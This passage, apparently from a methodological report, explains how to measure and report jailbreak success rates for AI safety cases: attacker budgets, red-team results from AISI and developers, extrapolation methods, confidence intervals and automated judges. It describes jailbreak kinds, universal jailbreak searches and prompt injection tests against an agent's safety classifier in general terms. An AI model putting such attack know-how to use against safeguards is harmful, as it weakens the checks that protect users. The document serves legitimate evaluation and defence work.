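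A developer can convert computation to money by multiplying it by the price of hardware or of a cloud contract. A budget in money can cover everything an attacker pays for, including staff, and it suits a one-off expense such as finding a universal jailbreak. But $10,000 buys more attempts each time prices fall, so a developer who states a budget in dollars should also give the date and the prices.

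OpenAI reported the attacker's budget for GPT-5.6 in hardware time. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, converted to the equivalent on Nvidia's A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million (own calculation). The total doesn't show how many attempts the programs made at each request, so it can't be used in the formula for K attempts.

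OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with all the safeguards running. The attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI added further protections. The second result covers only that one jailbreak, so it doesn't show what another 700,000 hours of searching would find against the improved system.

People found other jailbreaks in far less time. According to OpenAI, testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often "within hours". They had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and live readings from the classifiers. Even so, 700,000 hours of computing is not necessarily a bigger budget than a few hours of expert work.

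### How much is an expert's hour worth?

AISI often reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for one and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric".

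The 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, whereas the 7-hour result required the experts to develop a new jailbreak. The gap therefore depends on what other people had published as well as on the models' safeguards. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak, but a novice who copies the finished one from a website needs hardly any time.

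The experts are also improving. Davies reports that AISI's team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. Seven hours of work in 2025 may therefore be a harder test than seven hours in 2023, and a comparison across years could understate how much the safeguards have improved.

Luck also matters because AISI's comparisons give a single time for each model. Suppose that experts find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of one every 7 hours. A single search would then have a 13% chance of ending within an hour and a 14% chance of lasting more than 14 hours (own calculation). The 40-fold difference between AISI's two models is probably too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain a difference between 4 and 7 hours.

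Developers may also change the system after testing ends. The Decoder reported in 2026 that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the version customers use.

### A stronger helper gets more from each attempt

A hundred jailbreak attempts are more likely to succeed with a strong attacking model than with a weak one. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attacking models' own safety training, because a model that refuses to take part would look like a weak attacker. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests.

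The attackers' average success rate rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning (correlation above 0.84). Success fell sharply once the target's score was higher than the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues measure this gap by converting each score s to ln(s / (1 − s)) and subtracting the target's value from the attacker's. For an attacker that scores 62% and a target that scores 85%, the gap is 0.49 − 1.73, or about −1.2. For most targets, success follows an S-shaped curve as the gap changes. Three early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, so a target's resistance depends on more than its general ability.

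A developer who tests a new flagship model with a small helper model could report a low success rate mainly because the helper was too weak. He et al. gave every helper-model attack in their main comparison the same 7-billion-parameter helper. That makes the comparison between attacks fair, but it reveals little about how well they would work for an attacker with a much better model. The success rate will also go out of date as stronger helpers become available, even if the target never changes.

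More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to human attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, more capable targets may have done well because the attackers were less capable. A determined attacker can fix that by using a better model or attacking by hand.

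### Tests usually run without bans

In most automated tests, the attacker can fail as often as the budget allows, but a real customer who keeps sending dangerous prompts may lose their account. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can then move them to stricter blocking, cut off their access to some capabilities, or ban them.

Testers often have good reasons to switch off account bans and similar measures. During AISI's earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI disabled some of its mitigations and enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. If the testers had lost their accounts after a few failures, they would have learned little about the filters. But the resulting success rate is for an attacker who never gets banned.

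The attacker's budget can change the result a lot. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who is never banned would succeed within 100 attempts 39% of the time. If each failed attempt also has a 2% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with one account would succeed within 100 attempts 18% of the time, and only 20% of the time with no limit on attempts. With five accounts and no limit on attempts, the attacker would succeed 67% of the time (own calculation). Whether bans work therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure.

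Bans mostly hinder attackers who are still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who already has a reliable jailbreak needs few attempts and produces few refusals for the developer to notice. A developer that counts bans as a safeguard in its safety case would have to show how many attempts attackers get before losing access.

### From a small budget to a large one

Making 1,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that success under repeated sampling often follows a power law. If S stands for success within K attempts, then

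−ln(S) ≈ a × K^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the tester fits to the results at small budgets. Suppose that S is 10% within 10 attempts and 20% within 100. Then −ln(S) falls from 2.30 to 1.61, or by about 30%. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in attempts, S will be 32% within 1,000 attempts and 46% within 10,000 (own calculation). The constants differ between attacks, targets and judges, so a tester has to fit them again for each combination.

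Feng and colleagues explain where the power law comes from. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula at the start of this section. Across a whole test set, attacks succeed early on the easy requests and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so the overall success rate climbs much more slowly. This is the same uneven risk as in the worked example, but with a continuous range of chances instead of two groups.

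Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. If S(n) is the success rate within n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

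S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if attacks succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate within 1,000 attempts is 84% (own calculation).

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, using 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. They predicted success within 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method estimates each request's chance of success per attempt, p, and averages 1 − (1 − p)^1000 over the requests. Its error was 12.04 points. It fails because it estimates p as zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% probability of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but will almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

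SABER's average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but its errors mostly made the target look safer than it was, which is worrying for use in a safety case. Its average prediction was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points. A second concern is that the true success rate within 1,000 attempts was above 72% in every combination, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a model that fails on 0.5% of attempts. The few successes against such a model would provide much less information about α.

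SABER also assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has some chance of success above zero. If a filter reliably blocks certain requests, their chance may be zero, and the true curve will level off while the prediction keeps rising. The values of α and β are specific to one set of requests, so a tester who changes the set has to estimate them again.

### Rare failures after release

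After release, many people send many different prompts, and a developer may want to know whether any of them will work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a small sample. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, even if that chance is tiny. If n prompts have chances p1, p2 and so on up to pn, and each prompt gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is

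1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

which becomes the formula for K attempts when all the chances are equal.

The prompts most likely to succeed usually contribute most of the risk, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each prompt's chance of success, p, to a score, −ln(−ln(p)). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of how rare prompts scoring that high are, then extend the line to estimate p for the worst prompt in a sample many times larger.

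The main tests used between 100 and 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

Those tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test closer to real jailbreaking, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

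Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. A popular model receives billions of prompts a day, so a developer with a few thousand test prompts would have to extrapolate much further from a line fitted to ten points. The method also requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution, and it doesn't account for attackers who adapt.

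## How many requests must be tested?

In the worked example, attacks succeeded on 6 of 200 requests, or 3%. Another 200 requests of the same kind would probably have given a different figure, even with the same model and attacks. If attacks would succeed on exactly 3% of all the requests the developer could have picked, a random 200 would contain exactly six successes only 16% of the time. The developer would find three or fewer about 15% of the time and ten or more about 8% of the time (own calculation). The developer could therefore easily have published a rate of 1.5% or 5% for the same model.

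Statisticians call this variation *sampling error*. Testing more requests reduces it. Testers show how large the error may be by publishing a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

### The interval around 3%

The best-known method takes the observed rate p from n requests and calculates

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The *standard error* of a success rate *p* measured on *n* requests is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing it beside every test score, along with the number of questions. For 6 successes in 200 requests, the success rate is 3% and the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 5.4%.

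Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that scores need error bars but object to using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worse when the true rate is near zero, as developers hope it will be. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of 200 requests has a 37% chance of producing no successes (own calculation). The formula then gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the model cannot be jailbroken.

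The *Wilson interval* avoids this. The tester considers every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that goes with each possible rate. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a jailbreak succeeds on 6 of 200 requests, the measured success rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 6.4% (Wilson method). The interval extends further above 3% than below it because the true rate can't be less than zero.

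The *exact binomial interval* uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count of six or more, or of six or fewer, would have less than a 2.5% chance. The result here is 1.1% to 6.4%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the interval is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the data. For the worked example, the Bayesian interval is also 1.4% to 6.4%. All three methods give the same upper end here, so the choice between them hardly matters for a safety case.

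To roughly halve the width of the interval, the developer needs four times as many requests. For example, 24 successes in 800 requests would give an interval from 2.0% to 4.4%. Splitting the sample widens the interval. All six successes came from the 40 chemical requests, so the rate for chemistry is 15%, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 29%.

### When no attack succeeds

A tester who finds no successes can still put an upper bound on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 requests without a success, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

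In the worked example, none of the 40 biology requests succeeded. The rule gives an upper bound of 7.5% (the exact figure is 7.2%), so the true success rate could still be one in fourteen.

The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the high side. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval is about 3.7/n. Developers should state which they use, because the choice could affect whether a model meets a threshold.

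In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts a developer must test to rule out a given rate of harmful responses. Ruling out 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Confirming an improvement can be harder still. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, then gets no harmful responses on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. That result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the claim. If the claimed cut is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely supports the claim.

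*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, defines safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count." In its reported test, an evaluation tool raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This was below the 20% tolerance the testers had set beforehand, so the tool passed. Counting 54 smaller units instead, also without a false alarm, would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, but the testers based the verdict on the 20 components and gave the finer count only as description.

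### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

Jailbreak testers who make several attempts at each request must also choose whether to count requests or attempts. This choice changes the sample size tenfold in a prompt injection test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, all 720 attempts in auto mode failed against each of the three Claude models tested (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5).

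The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the jailbreak success rate if all 720 attempts are independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are.

The ten attempts at a scenario share the same task and attack, so they will often fail for the same reason. Counting them as independent overstates the sample size, just as polling 72 voters ten times each does not give a sample of 720.

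Both bounds can be correct because they cover different sets of scenarios. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this distinction in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guidance, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A bound of 0.4% is fair for the average success rate on these 72 scenarios, as long as the model's randomness makes repeated attempts at one scenario independent. The bound is about 4% for similar scenarios that Trajectory Labs did not write, because the 72 may not include a scenario that works every time. A safety case needs the higher figure because it concerns attacks that have not happened yet.

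In practice, repeated attempts are usually neither fully independent nor identical. Survey statisticians measure their similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts at one request are no more alike than attempts at different requests, and 1 if attempts at one request always have the same result. With m attempts per request, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones (720/5.5), and the upper bound would be 2.3% (own calculation). But nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt failed. Unless earlier tests show that ρ is low, 4% is the safer bound.

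Some earlier results suggest that ρ can matter a great deal. In the computer-screen test of Claude Opus 5 described above, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one of 14 scenarios. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlation between results in the same group. The clustered standard error here is 0.52 points, almost four times as large (own calculation). The share of vulnerable scenarios is even less certain, since the exact interval for 1 in 14 runs from 0.2% to 34%.

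Extra attempts at each question do have some value. Miller explains that the variance of a score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from randomness in the model's answers. Extra attempts reduce only the second part. In an example where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, a second attempt at each reduces the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Any further reduction requires new questions.

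Neither bound for auto mode covers kinds of attack missing from the test, and Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger reported later in August that a targeted attack on auto mode had succeeded in a small sample of runs.

### Requests that resemble each other

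Different requests can test nearly the same thing. If a tester writes eight chemical tasks and words each one five ways, the 40 requests may provide little more information than eight requests, one per task.

Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school mathematics problems, many of which came from the same templates with different names and numbers. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one sample of problems to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score 51% of the time, down from 99%.

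Clustered methods correct some of this, but they need many groups. Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, but with ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small in small tests, while a Bayesian model of the groups worked well.

Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier tests and widening the new interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. For success within 16 attempts, coverage was lower, at 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Jailbreak tests often report success within K attempts, so a developer who uses this correction should first check it on multi-attempt data.

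### Telling two systems apart

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. Before testing, they can calculate the *power* of the comparison, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. By convention, testers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. If the true rates are p1 and p2, the number of requests needed for each system is roughly

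n = 7.85 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

For 5% and 10%, this gives 432. A common refinement, which pools the two rates when testing for a difference, gives 435. The table uses this refinement and assumes that each system gets its own random set of requests (own calculation).

| True success rates | Requests needed per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 435 |
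| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |

In every row, one system is jailbroken twice as often as the other, but this difference becomes much harder to detect as the rates fall. A developer who tests 200 requests is very unlikely to be able to show that a new safeguard has cut the success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Testing both systems on the same requests makes the comparison more efficient, because some requests are easy to get any model to answer and others are hard. A request that gets past both systems, or neither, gives no information about which is safer. Suppose again that the true rates are 5% and 10%. If every request that gets past the safer system also gets past the other, about 155 requests are enough. If 3% of requests get past both, about 280 are needed. If successes on the two systems are unrelated, the number is back to about 435 (own calculation).

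Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in this way. The company had 1,053 paid testers each review one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and ran auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The difference is large enough to show that auto mode did better without using a formula.

The prompt injection test is less conclusive about what auto mode adds. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which presumably means 2 successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. With auto mode, there were none. If auto mode had no effect, two successes would both occur in the attempts without it about a quarter of the time (own calculation).

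The difference from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seems better supported. Attacks on that model in its own automatic review mode succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). Anthropic doesn't say how many scenarios those 42 successes came from, but with ten attempts at each scenario, it must be at least five. With exactly five, the usual paired test would narrowly fail to show a difference at the 5% level, while six would be enough (own calculation).

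Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, an ordinary test of ability needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. More attempts per question can partly make up for having fewer questions. With 198 questions, going from one attempt at each to ten reduces the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

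### Many comparisons and many attacks

The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely at least one will show a notable difference by chance. If a tester compares two equally safe models in five domains, with a separate test for each domain and a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% (own calculation).

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, gives an example of the correction. One setup produced safety failures in 6 of 72 cases, and the unmodified model in 1 of 72. The *p-value*, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two were equally safe, was 0.116. The testers applied Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. This raised the p-value to 0.579.

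A high p-value doesn't show that the setup is safe. The interval for the difference ran from 0.6 points fewer failures to 15.7 points more, so the setup could be considerably more dangerous. *PresenceBench* makes no claim either way. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the risk is low, so an inconclusive comparison should count against the developer.

A success rate can also mislead if the developer tests many attacks and reports only the best one. In one experiment, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested 36 versions of an attack. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests, about five times the average, and for every request at least one version worked. The 81% alone would mislead someone studying that type of attack, but the average matters less for a safety case because a real attacker can also try all the versions and keep whatever works. The developer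 should report the best result, the share of requests on which at least one version worked, and the number of versions tried. The developer should also check the best version on held-out requests.

Choosing the best-scoring of several safeguards biases the result in the opposite direction, making the reported success rate too low. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a filter, each on its own random set of 200 requests, and the true attack success rate is 3% for every version. There is an 80% chance that at least one version will score 1.5% or less (own calculation). If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the published rate will be at most half the true rate. Testing the chosen version on a new random set of requests would correct this.

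### Deciding when to stop

A tester who sees the results as they come in can also stop when they look good. Suppose a developer tests 100 requests, patches any successful jailbreaks and tests 100 new requests, repeating this until a round produces no successes. If the patches fix only the particular jailbreaks found, so that the true success rate on new requests stays at 1%, each round has a 37% chance of producing no successes, and the chance of at least one such round in five is 90% (own calculation). The developer can then truthfully publish "no successes in 100 requests" even though the true rate on new requests is still 1%.

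Developers should fix problems between rounds of testing. To avoid biasing the final figure, they can set the size of the last test before running it, publish its result whatever it is, and report how many rounds came before. Testers may also plan to check the results partway through, but the plan must include the rule for stopping, and the interval around the reported success rate must account for the extra checks.

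Official guidance now recommends planning of this kind for AI tests in general. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from an international network of government bodies that includes the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. It calls *preregistration* best practice, meaning that the testers document and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work with the model. It also advises them to:

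- choose the number of questions by a power analysis where possible;
- run several trials of each question;
- keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score;
- report standard errors or intervals with the results.

NAAIMES wrote its statistical advice mainly for tests of ability and explicitly excludes red-teaming of safeguards. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, also concerns automated benchmarks. The statistical advice still applies to a jailbreak test with a fixed set of requests and a fixed budget. It is harder to apply to an expert who changes tactics after every refusal, because the expert's attempts are not independent trials.

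## Can the automated judge be trusted?

The intervals in the previous section account for luck in the choice of requests, but their calculation treats every verdict by the judge as correct. In the worked example, the judge counted 10 of 2,000 responses as successes. A judge that wrongly counts one harmless response in 200 as a success would report about 10 even for a model that never gives harmful help. A judge that misses half the real successes would report about 10 if there were 20.

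### What each kind of judge counts as a success

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that". A program searches each response for these phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early jailbreak studies often worked this way. Phrase matching is fast and repeatable, but it counts gibberish as a success, along with any refusal whose wording isn't on the list.

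A *trained classifier* is a model that has learned from labelled examples, and those examples determine what it counts as a success. The classifier from HarmBench predicts whether a response carries out a described harmful behaviour, which is roughly a test of compliance. Some testers have instead used classifiers built to detect toxic content, which can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

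Many testers now give a general-purpose language model a *rubric*, or set of written scoring rules. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. If s and c are these two ratings, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. A vague answer scores low even though the model didn't refuse. This comes closer to measuring usable help, although an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong.

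Human experts can check whether someone could use an answer, at least in their own field, but they are slow and expensive, and their labels depend on their instructions. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, looked for the model's willingness to comply and ignored technical accuracy, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

The right definition of a successful jailbreak depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassing text does its damage as soon as the model writes it, so compliance may be enough to count as success. A safety case about chemical weapons needs a judge that checks whether the response contains usable help.

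### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight types of attack on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the results with phrase matching, a trained classifier and a larger Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. The table shows the share of requests counted as successes, pooled over the three models except in the last row.

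| Type of attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight types | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| None: plain requests, 100 attempts each (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight types according to phrase matching and the classifier, and the least successful according to the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone carry out the request.

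The classifier accepted far more of the translation results than the rubric judge did, but far fewer of the fiction and persuasion results, so neither is consistently stricter.

For the last row, the testers used no jailbreak and sent Llama 2 each request 100 times in its original wording. With one attempt per request, all three judges had reported zero successes. Within 100 attempts, every request produced at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, but some of these responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal manual check, which relied on one person's judgement, estimated that about 42% of requests had actually produced harmful help. This suggests that repetition alone got harmful help on many requests and that the rubric judge was much closer to the truth than phrase matching.

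These models are small, and two of them date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Nguyen and colleagues also had no independent reference labels, so when the judges disagreed, there was no way to tell which one was wrong. The judges did not always score the same response. When an attack produced several, phrase matching accepted any response without a refusal, while a separate program chose which one the classifier scored. The Qwen3 model that applied the rubric had also helped write the prompts for the persuasion attack, which it scored highest of the eight attacks.

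### Changing only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the judge by scoring the same responses in two ways. They used Garak, a popular open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model, to test Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini against 25 categories of attack. With up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, they collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's own judges, which mostly follow fixed rules, scored each pair, and so did a judge based on the language model Grok 4.1.

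The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. In the worst category they differed on 97%, so a Garak user who switched judges would get the opposite verdict on almost every response.

To find out which verdicts were better, Erez and colleagues had a third language model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and the newer Grok judge 89%, though Garak's own rules did better in four of the 22. Developers can probably afford to replace a bad judge, since replacing every default judge added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

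These accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Of the 14 disagreements, ten were responses that GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled as successes and four were successes it missed. One labeller and 200 responses are enough to show that GPT-5.2 is a reasonable reference, but not to establish a success rate to within a percentage point.

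Erez and colleagues also report that the choice of judge can move a success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They use a judge's rate of disagreement with GPT-5.2 as the margin of error. This is a worst case, because if a judge counts some failed attacks as successes and some successful attacks as failures, those mistakes partly cancel out.

Even when the judge is a language model, the measured success rate can depend heavily on which model is used. In tests on the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that one attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 88% across judge models. The judge also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run, and the choice of judge may have affected what the attack produced as well as how it was scored.

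### How mistakes distort the rate

Suppose that a share t of all responses are real successes. The judge detects all of them except the share it misses, its false-negative rate (FNR). It also wrongly counts some of the remaining 1 − t, in proportion to its false-positive rate (FPR). So on average

measured rate = (1 − FNR) × t + FPR × (1 − t)

If a model gives harmful help in 0.5% of attempts, 10 of 2,000 responses are real successes. A judge with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag eight of those and wrongly flag about 20 others. The measured rate would be 1.4%, almost three times the true rate (own calculation).

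If the true rate were 50%, the measured rate with the same judge would be 40.5%, because the judge would have many more successes to miss and fewer harmless responses to miscount. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel out on average when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 4.8% here. The measured rate is too high on average when the true rate is below that point, and too low when it is above.

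A low measured rate limits how high the FPR can be. In the worked example, a judge that wrongly counted 2% of harmless responses would have reported about 40 successes even if every response had been harmless, but the actual judge reported only 10. A low measured rate does not limit the FNR in this way. Missed successes are therefore the greater worry in a safety case that relies on a low rate, since they make the model look safer and can't be detected from the published figure.

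Judge errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge misses 10% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of harmless responses as successes on one system, while on the other it misses 24% and wrongly counts 16% (own calculation). Readers could not detect this problem if a developer reported only that its judge was 80% accurate.

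An automated judge can make more mistakes on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful help, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

### False positives build up over attempts

The formula above applies to single responses. When testers report success within K attempts, one false positive is enough to count the whole request as a success. If the model never gives harmful help and the judge's mistakes are independent, the expected share of requests counted as successes follows from the earlier formula for K attempts, with the FPR in place of p:

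1 − (1 − FPR)^K

With a false positive rate of 2% and independent mistakes, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 18% of requests within 10 attempts and on 87% within 100 (own calculation). In practice, mistakes on the same request are probably related. If the judge keeps misreading one kind of safe answer, its mistakes will cluster on the requests that produce that kind of answer, and a smaller share of requests will appear to fail.

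Some attacks also make many attempts and keep the response that looks most harmful, which favours responses that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. On one model tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's *precision* (the share of flagged responses that are real successes).

The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge has a false positive rate of 2% and its mistakes are independent, requiring two flagged responses out of ten would cut the share of requests falsely counted as successful jailbreaks from 18% to 1.6%. Two would be far too few for 100 attempts, because 60% of requests would still reach that number by mistake (own calculation). The rule would also discard any request on which the attacker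 succeeded only once.

When successes are rare, a person can read every flagged response. There are only ten in the worked example. But this check can only lower the published rate, because nobody looks for missed successes among the other 1,990 responses.

### Judges and jailbroken text

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary responses, but jailbreaks often produce strange ones. Mu's comparison gives a fairly good picture of current methods. It tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the judges needed a language model, and all five used the same one. That model had no safety refusals, because a judge that refuses to process harmful text makes additional errors.

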